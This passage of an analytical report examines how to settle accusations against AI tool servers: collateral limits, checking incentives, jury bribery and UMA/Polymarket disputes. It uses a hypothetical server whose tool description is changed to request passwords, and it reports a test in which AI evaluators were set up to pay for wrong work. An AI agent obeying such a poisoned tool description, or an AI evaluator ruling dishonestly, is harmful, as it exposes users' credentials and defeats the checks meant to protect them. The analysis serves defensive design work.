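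When the outcome was a simple count of recognitions, random praise earned a small profit and honest praise earned nothing. Praise made a paper more visible, so more people read and cited it, which seemed to confirm the praise. Prost then compared each paper's recognitions with the number expected from its reads. Under this measure, honest praise gained 1.3% of the stake on average, random praise lost 1.3%, and the coalition lost 0.3%.

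The design largely failed to settle criticism. Under the default rules, 98% of honest criticisms ended without a result, compared with 51% of honest praise. Criticised papers had an average of 1.4 unconnected reads by the time of settlement, while praised papers had 79. This was mainly because the criticised papers were already unpopular and few people outside their field read them. When Prost removed the effect of criticism on visibility, 97% of criticisms still had no result.

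None of the remedies worked well. Prost tried requiring everyone to devote 15% of their reading to criticised papers, but this lowered the unsettled share only to 81% and made the ranking of authors noticeably less accurate. A looser definition of "unconnected" lowered that share to 84% but made random praise profitable again. In a separate calculation, fear of loss also discouraged criticism. Assessors indifferent to risk criticised 39% of clearly overrated papers, while strongly risk-averse ones criticised only 15%.

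The simulated assessors followed fixed strategies and didn't learn from their gains and losses, so the results don't show that honesty is an equilibrium. None of the numbers come from real readers or attackers.

### What could carry over to tool servers

Criticism of a server should be easier to settle than criticism of a paper, because a scorer can test the server to get the missing evidence. If a reporter claims that read_invoice now asks for passwords, the scorer can have ten unconnected clients request the tool list within a minute. This resembles Prost's untested suggestion that a randomly chosen panel examine a paper when someone stakes enough on criticising it. A panel of clients would be less useful if the fault happened only once, or if the server recognised the panel's requests and hid the fault. A 26-week wait would also be far too long when a server is stealing passwords.

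Measuring outcomes per call would carry over directly. A high score brings a server more calls, and therefore more successful ones, so scoring by total successes would tend to reinforce high scores. Returning the collateral when a case remains unresolved would also protect honest reporters, but it would let dishonest ones make, at little cost, accusations that nobody can check.

Excluding connected reporters would be harder. MagMell records who wrote papers together and who vouched for whom, and a new identity normally needs someone to vouch for it before it can earn a reputation. But many tool-server reporters are identified only by cryptographic keys, with no visible links between them even when one person owns them all.

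MagMell also combines signals differently, which could fix a weakness in Carroll's weights, since these may let a server with a large stake and many endorsers score well despite bad behaviour. Prost takes the lowest of several signals, so a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. In one simulated attack, fake identities gave a newcomer 400 endorsements. When the score was an average of the signals, the newcomer rose by 42 percentile points. Under the lowest-signal rule, it fell by 62 because its endorsers had low standing. However, the lowest-signal rule ranked honest accounts less accurately, with a correlation of 0.51 between rank and true quality, compared with 0.62 for the average.

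Prost's results also show that comparing authors with everyone else can miss colluders. One rule marked down roughly the 2% of authors who most often returned favours, but the coalition made up 5% of authors, so most of its members looked normal. Coalition members still ranked 34 percentile points above honest authors of similar quality. After Prost added a fixed limit, marking down anyone who returned more than half of the recognition they received, they ranked 27 points below. The risk of this limit catching an honest author by chance is 5.8% for someone with five recognitions and 0.3% for someone with 20, so a scorer should wait for a reasonable number of reports before applying a rule like this.

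### When demanding more accusers backfires

To guard against false accusations, a scorer might act only after several reporters accuse the same server. Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, use a mathematical model to show how this can make each accusation less informative. In their example, an employer has the opportunity to mistreat two employees. Each employee sees only what happens to them, and both decide at the same time whether to accuse the employer. A judge then convicts if the employer is likely enough to have committed at least one offence.

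If someone has an 80% chance of being guilty of each of two independent offences, pooling the accusations gives a 96% chance (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) that they committed at least one. But offenders can choose how many offences to commit, so the offences may not be independent.

When the punishment is severe, the model leads to the following chain of events:

- The judge convicts only if both employees accuse. If one accusation could be enough, two would make conviction certain, and the employer would never risk an offence. The judge would then have no reason to believe any accusation.
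- Knowing this, the employer mistreats one employee at most.
- An employee who was mistreated therefore expects the other to have seen nothing. A lone accusation will fail and may bring retaliation, so the victim is less willing to speak.
- An employee who saw nothing thinks it more likely that the other was mistreated. If they have private reasons to want a conviction, a false accusation now looks more likely to succeed.

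Accusations therefore depend less on what really happened, and offences become more common. Adding witnesses makes this worse. With more than two witnesses, the judge convicts only if all of them accuse, and even their combined reports contain less information than before.

An operator could exploit a fixed rule in the same way. If a scorer ignores lone accusers, the operator of the invoice server can steal from one customer at a time. Most victims would have good reason to stay quiet, because each knows that other customers have probably seen nothing wrong and that they could lose their collateral or their account with the server if they make an unsupported accusation.

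This argument assumes that each offence has a single witness, that there is no hard evidence, and that accusers suffer more when their accusation fails. An outage or a changed tool description usually affects many customers at once, so a reporter who sees one can expect others to see it too. Signed tool definitions would also be hard evidence, which a single reporter could supply.

Pei and Strulovici find two remedies. The first is to judge each accusation separately, so that the case for one offence doesn't depend on whether someone else reports a different one. In their model, this makes reports highly informative and offences rare when punishment is severe. The second is to make punishment milder, so that a single accusation can lead to a conviction. Fewer people then commit offences, but those who do may commit more of them.

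The number of reporters that a scorer requires before penalizing a tool server should therefore depend on the fault. It makes sense to require several unconnected reports of downtime or a changed description, because other clients can check for the same fault. If the report is that one customer's data was stolen, a scorer would do better to examine that customer's evidence on its own, and perhaps begin with a small penalty.

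## How much collateral should a reporter put up?

If one customer's accusation can cost an operator money, a rival has a reason to pose as a customer and make a false one. Collateral should make false accusations unprofitable, but it can also put off honest customers. The right amount depends mainly on how often the judges decide cases correctly.

### Two limits

Suppose a rival falsely accuses the invoice server. The rival gains B if the judges believe the accusation. With probability d they reject it, and the rival loses the collateral C. On average the rival gains (1 − d)B − dC, so the lie doesn't pay if

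C > (1 − d)B / d

Now suppose the accusation is true. The reporter spends e on gathering evidence and filing the case. With probability q the judges uphold the accusation and the reporter earns a reward R. Otherwise the reporter loses C. The average result is qR − (1 − q)C − e, which is positive if

C < (qR − e) / (1 − q)

The collateral has to lie between these two limits. Let B be $500, R $100 and e $10, and suppose the judges are equally good at recognising true and false accusations:

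| How often the judges are right | Liars stop above | Honest reporters stop above | Collateral that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $333 | $125 | None |
| 70% | $214 | $200 | None |
| 80% | $125 | $350 | $125 to $350 |
| 90% | $56 | $800 | $56 to $800 |

With these sums, collateral works only if the judges are right at least about 71% of the time. Collateral therefore depends on accurate judging and can't replace it. The security company OpenZeppelin (2023) likewise said of the bonds in UMA, a system that settles bets for the website Polymarket, that false claims are pointless if the final vote works correctly. That is a big assumption, since The Defiant cites a Wall Street Journal finding that in roughly one in five disputes at least one voter had a financial stake in the answer.

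Judges may also be better at rejecting false accusations than at upholding true ones, or the reverse. A jury that wants hard evidence might reject 95% of false accusations but uphold only 30% of true ones. The limits are then $26 and $29, so even modest collateral would deter honest reporters.

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) derives a version of the upper limit for Recourse, its design for compensating people when an AI agent's tool use causes damage. Anyone can dispute a claim by putting up a bond, and a successful challenger wins the claimant's bond. If the bonds are equal and checking costs little, a dispute is worthwhile only for a challenger who is more than 50% sure of winning. Halving the challenger's bond lowers this threshold to 33% but also makes nuisance disputes cheaper.

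### A tenth of the requested slash

Carroll's minimum collateral is 10% of the requested slash, which is supposed to make frivolous reports "economically irrational". If the operator has staked $1,000, the 50% cap limits any request to $500, so the minimum is at most $50. If the judges reject 80% of false accusations, the liar in the example still gains $60 on average (0.2 × $500 − 0.8 × $50). The judges would have to reject more than 91% for the $50 to deter the liar.

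The minimum does deter smaller lies. At 80% accuracy, $50 would deter anyone who stood to gain less than $200 by lying. But the rule ties collateral to the operator's stake, while a liar's gain depends on how much business the server would lose. A popular server with a stake of only $100 would be a tempting target, because a reporter would never have to put up more than $5 to accuse it.

The rules for tool servers don't guarantee reporters any of the slashed money. If R is zero, the upper limit is below zero, and a reporter who cares only about money stays silent even when no collateral is required. Some customers will report anyway, out of anger or to protect others, but they can't be expected to risk much.

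### Who stays silent

The upper limit is based on average losses, so it counts a 20% chance of losing $300 as a $60 loss. A reporter with $400 in the bank would probably see that risk as worse than losing $60. At 80% accuracy and $300 in collateral, an honest reporter gains $10 on average but has a one in five chance of losing $310. With $150 in collateral, the average gain rises to $40, and the liar still loses $20 on average. Collateral should therefore be close to the lower limit, even where the formula allows much more.

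A reporter who is right about the facts can still lose money. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket $10k bet on NASCAR race turns to $60k dispute* describes a trader who sent UMA 40 settlement proposals, one for each driver, a minute after a race ended. Each proposal required a bond of 750 USDC, so the trader put up 30,000 USDC in total. Other users disputed all 40 because the trader hadn't waited for the post-race inspection, although the inspection later confirmed the winner. A reporter who sees a real fault but misreads the filing rules faces the same risk.

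People who pay a cent per call have little reason to report a bad server. If the invoice server takes a cent each from 100,000 customers and returns nothing, they lose $1,000 in total, but none of them would spend $10 to recover a cent. Filing fees make this worse. In a worked example from *Accord* (2026), a design for settling disputes on the Solana blockchain, the filer pays 20 USDC in a dispute over 2,000 USDC. That seems reasonable when the dispute is over a freelancer's fee, but it is 2,000 times the price of a one-cent call.

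Other victims fear retaliation. If the operator closes the account of anyone who accuses it, and the account is worth $70 to the reporter, the cost of reporting rises from $10 to $80. At 80% accuracy, the upper limit on collateral then falls to zero. Carroll's related design hides the reporter's identity from the investigators, but an operator could often recognise a customer from the time of the disputed call.

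Customers who could afford to report may wait for someone else to do it. Suppose each customer would gain $50 if anybody stopped the server, and reporting costs $10. A lone customer would report. With several customers, there is an equilibrium in which each reports just often enough that the others can expect the same payoff from reporting as from waiting. Two customers would each report 80% of the time, leaving a 4% chance that neither does. Ten would each report 16% of the time, and the chance that nobody reports would rise to 17%.

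### Why checking stops when cheating is rare

Someone has to look for a fault before anyone can report it, and looking earns nothing if there is nothing to find. Researchers call this the verifier's dilemma and have studied it mostly in optimistic rollups, which are blockchains that process transactions separately and post the results to a main chain. Each result stands unless someone challenges it within a set period. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) explains that checkers have no incentive to check if errors never occur.

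Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, show that neither side can settle on one fixed choice. If customers always checked, operators would stop cheating. Customers would then stop checking, and cheating would pay again. In equilibrium, each side acts with a probability that leaves the other indifferent. Let k be the cost of a check, D the deposit that a cheat forfeits to the checker, L the checker's loss from undetected cheating, and U the cheat's gain. Then

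chance of cheating = k / (D + L)

chance of checking = U / (D + U)

If k is $1, D is $400, L is $100 and U is $1,600, the operator cheats 0.2% of the time and the customer checks 80% of the time. Raising D to $1,600 reduces cheating to 0.06%, but checking falls to 50% because there is less cheating to find. Users are still slightly safer, since undetected cheating falls from 0.04% to 0.03%.

Extra checkers don't help in this model. The chance that at least one of them checks stays the same, while each expects a smaller share of the reward. With the sums in Mamageishvili and Felten's example, false claims are almost four times as common with twelve checkers as with one. Mamageishvili and Felten expect real systems to be safer than this, because some people check out of principle or to protect their reputation. A system still needs spare checkers in case some go offline.

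For tool servers, the dilemma depends on the type of check. A client can compare today's tool description with yesterday's with almost no effort, so it may as well check every time. Testing whether an invoice tool returns the right totals requires paid calls and perhaps a person's time, so customers are more likely to neglect it.

In simulations of Recourse, losses rose from 3,782 units to 18,853 when claimants exaggerated and nobody challenged them. The data were synthetic, so the fivefold increase is weak evidence about real losses. Bindschaedler and colleagues expect low-value cases to remain exposed until someone pays people to watch them.

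One remedy is to penalise people who don't check, whether or not there was anything to find. *Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) proposes that a rollup occasionally pick a checker at random and ask for two values that only someone who had processed the latest transactions would know. In Lee's model, everyone keeps checking even if fewer than 1% of rounds include a test and the penalty for failing to respond is below $1,000. A scorer for tool servers would need a similar test, such as asking for the exact text of a server's current description.

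Another remedy is to plant errors. According to *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022), the verification system Truebit makes participants post wrong results from time to time so that checkers have something to find. A scorer could do this with faulty control servers. If a check costs $1 and finding a planted fault pays $400, checking is profitable when more than one check in 400 finds such a fault. The scorer would then pay out about $1 per check, so planting faults doesn't make checking cheaper, but it rewards only those who check.

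### Rewards

A larger reward raises the upper limit on collateral, but a successful liar collects the reward too. Suppose the liar's $500 consists of the $100 reward and $400 in business taken from the invoice server. If the reward rises to $400, the liar stands to gain $800. At 60% accuracy, any collateral between $533 and $575 now works, where no amount did before. But the reward would use up all of a 40% slash, and few customers could put up $550. If the judges are right only half the time, no reward is large enough to make any amount of collateral work.

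A generous reward also lets a guilty operator recover its penalty by accusing itself through a second key. If reporters received the whole penalty, the operator would lose nothing. The model in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (Lee, Nguyen and Lee, 2025) therefore destroys part of the penalty. If a reporter's share were a quarter, an operator that reported itself and was slashed $400 would still lose at least $300.

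Self-accusation could be especially useful to an operator under Carroll's rules, which allow only one case per incident. After a serious rug pull, the operator could put up $10 in collateral, accuse itself of a minor unannounced change and request a 10% slash. The rules would apparently then prevent anyone else from seeking a 50% slash for the same incident, whether or not the jury accepted the operator's request. Letting other reporters join a case and request a heavier penalty would close this gap.

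A system also needs a rule for who gets the reward when several people report the same fault. If only one can win, and ten customers each spend $10 on evidence, the reward has to be at least $100 to cover their costs. Lee and colleagues show that the problem is worse if reporters can pay to go first, because they may bid away the whole reward. Splitting the reward among everyone with a valid accusation removes this race, but it must still cover all their costs. With tool servers, splitting it would also tempt people to copy an accusation or file it under several keys.

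### Pools, escalating bonds and refunds

Arbitrum, a large rollup, runs a bonded challenge system on Ethereum, which *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) dates to February 2025. Arbitrum requires a bond of 3,600 ETH to propose a result and pays proposers a fee to make up for the interest they lose. It acknowledges that such large bonds may keep out small participants unless they can pool their money. The system therefore lets strangers pool funds without having to trust each other, and gives them about 6.4 days to fund a joint response to a false result.

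Fifty customers of the invoice server could likewise put up $3 each to raise $150. One of them would still have to spend the $10 on evidence, so the pool should repay that person first. But a public appeal for funds would warn the operator, and the server might keep stealing data while customers raised the money.

A scorer could also ask for less collateral from reporters with good records, since they would lose their standing if they lied. This would help an experienced reporter with little money, but not a first-time victim. UMA's experience suggests that records and competence matter as well as money. UMA puts its dispute rate at about 1.3%, but it still moved from open proposing to managed proposers, partly because inexperienced users kept posting wrong answers despite the bonds. The low rate doesn't prove that undisputed answers were right, because a wrong answer stands if nobody disputes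 it.

With escalating bonds, a reporter starts with a small sum and adds more only if the operator contests the case. Some guilty operators may give in early, which would save everyone money. But if the bond starts at $10 and doubles each time, it reaches $320 after five doublings, and a rich operator can keep going until a poor reporter has to stop. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) avoids this by using winnings from early disputes to fund later ones, so the honest party's own bond stays constant. That works against many opponents in turn, but a reporter with a single opponent wins nothing until the case is over and would need money from a pool or a sponsor.

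Refunds for inconclusive cases may help more than any of these. Suppose the evidence is clear in 20% of cases and the judges guess in the rest, so they are right 60% of the time. With the original reward of $100, no amount of collateral works. If the judges instead declare the unclear cases unresolved and return the collateral, an honest reporter never loses it and gains 0.2 × 100 − 10, or $10 on average. A liar never wins, and loses the collateral in one case out of five.

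This assumes that an unresolved accusation does the server no harm. If it drives away enough customers to earn the liar $50, the collateral has to exceed $200, so scorers shouldn't lower a server's score over an unresolved case. Refunds can also be slow. After the main result, Arbitrum needs a further phase of disputes to decide which challengers get their bonds back.

### Can anyone collect the stake?

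These calculations assume that the loser pays. In Carroll's design, the operator's $1,000 stake is only an authorisation to spend from the operator's own wallet. Yet Carroll (2026), in *Economic Accountability as an Architectural Primitive*, describes a stake as "irrevocably forfeited" after verified misbehaviour, and elsewhere calls the authorised funds "algorithmically seizable".

The wallet protocol doesn't support those descriptions. *Nostr Wallet Connect (NWC)*, a draft standard, lets an app send payment requests to a wallet that the user controls. When the user connects the two, the app receives a limited budget or set of permissions, as OpenSats' *Nostr Wallet Connect* explains. To collect a $400 slash, the system would have to send a request, which the wallet might not pay. The standard includes error codes for a wallet with too little money, a budget that has run out and a key with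 no wallet connected. Users can revoke keys at any time. They can also run the wallet software themselves, so a hostile operator could make it ignore the request.

Regular balance checks wouldn't solve this. The protocol has a command for requesting the balance, but software under the operator's control can return any number. Hold invoices do lock money, but the standard recommends settling or cancelling them within a few minutes to avoid tying up payment channels. That is too short for Carroll's evidence period, which lasts at least 48 hours. If the system kept renewing the invoices, the operator could refuse the next one as soon as an accusation arrived.

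Scorers could treat a refusal as a withdrawal of the stake and lower the server's score. That would hurt an operator who wanted to stay in business, but not one who had already taken the data and planned to leave. Carroll concedes that slashing is not a legal remedy, and suing an operator known only by a key would be difficult.

Reporters' collateral would have the same weakness if it were also a wallet authorisation, and the rules don't specify whether it is. If the system could collect from only one in three liars who lose, the lower limit on collateral needed to deter lying would triple from $125 to $375 when judges are 80% accurate. Honest reporters who always pay would still stop reporting above $350, so no amount would both deter liars and keep honest reporters, even with fairly accurate judges.

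Recourse avoids this problem by having the operator, or a guarantor, lock a bond in a smart contract before the agent acts. The contract then pays successful claims even if the operator objects. So far it runs only on a test network, but it shows that a system can collect without relying on a trusted company. The drawback is idle capital, since one sample contract locks $10,000 to cover claims of up to $1,000 each. Locking a reporter's collateral would be much cheaper. At 5% annual interest, holding $150 through a two-day evidence period and a seven-day appeal window would cost about 18 cents.

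## Who settles disputes, and can they be bought?

Collateral works only if somebody can distinguish true accusations from false ones, and sometimes a program can. If the invoice server signs its tool definitions, a program can verify both signatures, compare the two texts and find that they differ. But it can't determine whether the change was malicious. The new sentence about saved passwords might have been written by the operator, or by someone who stole the operator's signing key. Many disputes combine what Sun and colleagues call objective tasks, which have a condition that a machine can check, and subjective tasks, which need judgement.

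| Accusation | What a machine can settle | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The description changed | Whether the server signed both versions | Whether the change was harmful, and who made it |
| The total was wrong | Whether the agreed code gives that total for that invoice | Whether the invoice itself was ambiguous |
| The call failed | Very little, unless a third party relayed it | Whose connection was at fault |
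| The server leaked an invoice | Whether the leaked copy matches the original | Whether someone else leaked it |

People can also agree on the facts but disagree about the rules. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026) describes a bet on whether the company Strategy would sell any Bitcoin by 31 May. Strategy sold 32 coins between 26 and 31 May but disclosed the sale on 1 June. The two sides argued over whether the sale had to be public by the deadline. A rule that punishes tool servers for unannounced changes could cause a similar dispute if an operator announced a change only on its own website.

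### Four ways to reach a decision

Re-execution suits disputes about a calculation. Suppose the operator and a customer run the same program on the same invoice and get different totals. Repeating the whole calculation on a blockchain would cost too much, so they narrow down the disagreement first. They divide the calculation into eight stretches, compare the program's state at the end of each, and find the first stretch where their states differ. They divide that stretch into eight again, and repeat this until only one step is left. A smart contract then executes that step to determine who was right.

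AgentChain's developers describe a system like this in the discussion thread for the ERC-8004 standard by De Rossi and colleagues. They claim it can narrow four billion steps to one in 11 rounds, which fits the arithmetic, since 8^11 is about 8.6 billion. Anyone can challenge a result within 24 hours, or up to 48 when the network is busy, and the loser of the challenge forfeits a bond. So far, the contract connecting the system to ERC-8004 runs on a test network.

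An honest party who meets the deadlines wins this game no matter how rich the opponent is. But both sides need the same program and inputs, and the program has to give the same answer every time. That excludes most remote tool servers, which run private code on live data.

The parties can name an arbitrator in advance, who can rule on any dispute after reading the evidence, perhaps within minutes. The betting company Kalshi settles its own disputes in roughly this way, as did its rival Polymarket until 2022. A known company has a reputation to protect, and a dissatisfied customer can sue it. But an attacker has to corrupt only the arbitrator. Sun and colleagues point out that an arbitrator without a bond, who risks only future income, can be bribed for no more than that income. If the arbitrator expects to earn another $50 from the job, $60 could buy a ruling that saves the operator $400.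 Two other projects in the ERC-8004 thread, AgentBond and ALIA, use panels of three instead. AgentBond's panel decides by two votes, so an attacker would need to bribe two reviewers.

Kleros, a blockchain court, draws jurors at random, with odds proportional to their stake. The jurors read the evidence and vote. Jurors who vote with the majority earn a fee, and the rest lose part of their stake. The losing party can pay for an appeal to a jury of twice the size plus one, so a jury of 3 can grow to 7, then 15, then 31.

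UMA, which settles bets for Polymarket, lets all its token holders vote on disputes. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes the steps. Someone proposes an answer and puts up a bond. If nobody disputes it within a set period of two hours to two days, the answer stands. A dispute can lead to a vote that takes 48 to 96 hours, and voters who choose the losing answer pay a penalty. On Polymarket, the first dispute usually leads to a new proposal, and a vote follows if someone disputes that too. Voters can choose "too early" as well as yes or no.

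| Method | Can it judge malice? | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Re-execution | No | To keep every honest challenger from responding in time |
| Appointed arbitrator | Yes | One corrupt person |
| Random jury | Yes | Most of the seats in one case |
| Token vote | Yes | Enough of the votes cast |

### The odds of capturing a jury

If an attacker holds 30% of the stake from which a court draws its jurors, each seat has a 30% chance of going to the attacker. (With a large pool, we can treat the draws as independent.) The attacker wins a jury of three by getting two or three seats:

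3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027 = 21.6%

Larger juries help as long as the attacker holds less than half the stake. Above half, they make things worse.

| Jurors | Attacker with 30% of the stake wins | Attacker with 55% of the stake wins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 57% |
| 7 | 12.6% | 61% |
| 15 | 5.0% | 65% |
| 31 | 1.0% | 71% |

These figures assume that every other juror votes correctly. If honest jurors are each independently wrong 10% of the time, the attacker's chance of winning a jury of 15 rises from 5% to 15%. An attacker who brings 20 false cases against different servers, each with a 5% chance of success, has a 64% chance of winning at least one.

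Large juries are expensive. Suppose each juror charges $1 to read a case, which is not much for a few minutes' work. In a dispute over a one-cent call, three jurors would cost 300 times the amount in dispute, and 15 would cost 1,500 times. A case that went through juries of 3, 7, 15 and 31 would cost $56. Even if software jurors charged a tenth of a cent each, a jury of 15 would cost more than the call.

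A court could combine complaints. If 100,000 customers each lost a cent, their combined case would be worth $1,000, and 15 jurors would cost 1.5% of that. It could also hear one dispute in 1,000, chosen at random, and multiply the penalty by 1,000. A dishonest operator would still lose an average of a cent per bad call. But an honest operator whose call failed by accident would face the same average loss, and one wrong verdict would cost that operator $10 instead of a cent.

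### A bribe that nobody has to pay

Jurors who earn money for voting with the majority are open to an unusual bribe, which *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) credits to Andrew Miller. P is what a juror earns for matching the majority, and epsilon is a small extra amount.

Suppose the invoice server really did ask for passwords, and each of 15 jurors earns $1 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. The operator puts money into a smart contract that will pay $1.10 to anyone who votes "not guilty", but only if the jury finds the operator guilty. Each juror now faces these payoffs:

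| | Most others vote guilty | Most others vote not guilty |
|---|---|---|
| You vote guilty | $1 | $0 |
| You vote not guilty | $1.10, from the operator | $1 |

Voting "not guilty" pays a juror more in both columns. If all the jurors vote that way for the money, the operator wins and the contract pays nothing, because the bribe is due only if the operator loses. The operator needs to lock up at most $7.70, since no more than seven of the 15 jurors can be on the losing side. The jurors don't have to believe the plan will work, because the operator has promised to cover them if it fails.

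In a comment on *The P + epsilon attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)*, DanielVarga objects that the table leaves out the case where one juror decides the result. If the other 14 are split seven to seven, both votes earn $1, and even a slight preference for the truth should be enough to make the juror vote honestly. But a juror will rarely expect an exact tie. Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, shows how an attacker can exploit this kind of situation among cryptocurrency miners. If each miner barely affects whether an attack succeeds, and others bear most of the damage, each will join for a small bribe. Jurors may differ, but the result casts doubt on the idea that having many small voters makes bribery expensive.

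Buterin also notes that Bitcoin-style mining has the same weakness in theory but has survived, perhaps because enough miners are honest for other reasons. The same may be true of jurors.

### Defences against the bribe

Designers can make jurors lose a deposit when they vote with the minority. If each juror stands to lose $50, an operator who wants to bribe them has to promise each juror $51.10 and lock up as much as $357.70. The bribe still makes sense if the operator would otherwise lose $400 and expects to get the money back. Buterin describes Paul Sztorc's version, in which the penalty grows as the vote gets closer, until the minority loses everything. This makes bribery more expensive, but it also punishes honest jurors most heavily in the hardest cases.

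Appeals force the attacker to promise bribes to larger juries, but the honest side has to fund the appeal. With 31 jurors and the same $50 penalty, the operator has to lock up $766.50. Buterin considered a stronger form, in which each round of voting decides who earns the reward for the previous one, so the attacker seems to need control of every later round. But he found that if the attacker actually pays to control one round far in the future, jurors in all the earlier rounds will expect the lie to win and vote for it now.

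Jurors could also work together to take the attacker's money. If 51% vote for the truth and 49% against it, the truth wins and the attacker has to pay the 49%. But each juror in the 51% would earn more by switching sides, so the plan fails.

In a secret vote, jurors submit sealed votes and open them only after voting has closed. This stops them from copying a large holder's vote, but they can still agree beforehand how to vote. UMA uses this method and claims in the title of a June 2025 post that it "Prevents Collusion", but its voters debate each case on the chat service Discord. Jurors can also still be bribed, because once the votes are open, a contract can check who voted as instructed. Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025), who study bribery in blockchain consensus, explain that contracts can often verify dishonest acts from signatures or other cryptographic proofs and pay for them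 automatically. Blocking such payments would require votes to stay secret permanently and jurors to have no way to prove how they voted. Even then, a juror could sell the voting key in advance.

*Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* points to another defence UMA uses, which is to pay voters in a token that should lose value if people stop trusting the system. That gives large holders a reason to vote honestly, but someone with 0.01% of the tokens may lose less from one bad verdict than the bribe pays.

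All of these defences can fail against a big enough attacker. Buterin (2015) writes in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* that a successful attack may cost the attacker nothing. Splitting the system is meant to make the attacker lose money. After a corrupt verdict, honest users copy the records into a new version without the attacker's tokens and move there, leaving the attacker with tokens that few people want. This might work once, after a scandal, but nobody would split a court over a $400 slash, and a new version can't recover dollars that the old one has already paid out.

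### The Ukraine minerals vote

The best-known dispute over a UMA vote began with a bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April 2025. According to *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (Malwa, 2025), the market was worth $7 million, and anyone could propose an answer with a bond of $750. Between 24 and 25 March, the price of "yes" rose from 9% to 100%. Neither country had announced an agreement, but UMA's voters settled the bet as "yes", so a "yes" share bought for 9 cents before the jump paid a dollar.

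Many traders accused a large token holder of forcing the result. Crypto Valley Journal puts that holder's share at 25% of the votes, but *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* (2025) implies that a result needs about 65%. If so, other voters must have supplied at least 40%. They may have been deceived, feared ending up in the minority, or honestly read the rules differently, and the vote alone can't show which.

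Polymarket told its users that the result was unexpected and had come too soon, because nobody had confirmed a deal. It still refused refunds, saying this was not a "market failure", and promised clearer rules. The foundation behind UMA has since denied the broader charge of manipulation. A spokesman said in 2026 that it had never seen credible evidence of this, and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money.

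On 6 August, UMA's voters approved the main rule change, a contract that Polymarket could manage itself, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. Poettcker (2025) had proposed it in *UMIP-189*. In markets where Polymarket applies a whitelist, only approved addresses can now propose answers. They need at least five proposals in the past six months and an accuracy above 95%, according to UMA's *Default proposer whitelist*. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) claims that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month.

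These figures suggest that the list reduced careless mistakes. But the minerals bet went wrong in the vote, and according to UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025), the change preserves the principle of open dispute resolution. A user quoted by the Polymarket Guide similarly objected that the problem lay in checking proposals rather than making them. A representative of UMA's foundation replied that the approved addresses had already made 96% of recent proposals.

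The list also left proposing concentrated among a few participants. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) reports that one address made 66% of the proposals under the new contract in September 2025 and 45% in November. In those months, 99.8% to 99.9% of first proposals matched the final result. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because a proposal that nobody disputes automatically becomes the final result.

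### UMA and Kleros in 2026

Few bets lead to a dispute. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counted 2,358 disputed markets, less than 1% of those that UMA had settled. Polymarket says that only 0.2% of its contracts reach a UMA vote. But the number of disputes is growing quickly. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation from May 2026, reports more than 1,150 disputed bets so far that year, more than in all of 2025.

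The Journal's investigation found that voters had money on the outcome in roughly one in five disputes. It also traced at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts, and found that the ten largest wallets cast over half the votes in most disputes. Voters can also place bets after a dispute has begun. Trading continued within 24 hours in 2,347 of the 2,358 disputed markets.

UMA's penalty for voting with the minority may not deter a voter who has a large bet on the result. If a voter would lose $100 for being in the minority but would be $5,000 better off with a false result, voting dishonestly pays when it has more than a 2% chance of changing the outcome. A voter with a tenth of the votes may well have that much influence, though a small holder does not.

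One voter who bet on the disputes he helped decide defended the practice to the Journal, arguing that voters with nothing at stake spend "five minutes max" on a case, while those with bets do proper research. He may be right about the effort, but research can turn up good arguments for either side, and a bet gives the voter a reason to prefer one. A tool-server court would face the same choice between informed voters and impartial ones, because the people who know most about invoice servers are those who run them, sell them or depend on them.

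Larger disputes followed. The Strategy bet had more than $60 million in trading volume. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" peace. In July, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process for settling bets is open to manipulation. By October, Polymarket was testing a system that can take answers from UMA, Chainlink and other sources (The Block, *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral*, 2026), and it planned to use the system for new markets from 2 November. This could reduce the number of votes on prices and other facts that a data feed can supply, but a feed can't resolve disputes over the meaning of words such as "permanent".

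The evidence on Kleros is thinner. Sun and colleagues assessed it in October 2026 from its documentation and viewed its resistance to fake identities favourably, so they were judging the rules for drawing jurors, not how well those jurors decide. They also found that outsiders generally have only limited means of checking the evidence behind a verdict in staked arbitration.

### AI models as judges

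Software judges could make small disputes affordable. ERC-8183, a draft standard for paying agents, already allows them. The client locks the payment in a contract and picks an evaluator, which can be a person or a program and doesn't need to post a bond. If the evaluator approves the work, the provider gets the money. If the evaluator rejects the work or does nothing until the deadline, the client can get a refund, so an evaluator who favours the client can help it by doing nothing.

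Sun and colleagues ran the standard's reference contract on a private network, using tasks with known answers. When the evaluator could decide however it chose, the contract paid for all 12 incorrect submissions and only 8 of 16 correct ones. The researchers had set up the evaluators' misconduct in advance, so these results show that the contract carries out whatever the evaluator decides, not how often real evaluators get it wrong. When a program checked the answers and providers could run it themselves, the contract paid for all 16 correct submissions and none of the incorrect ones.

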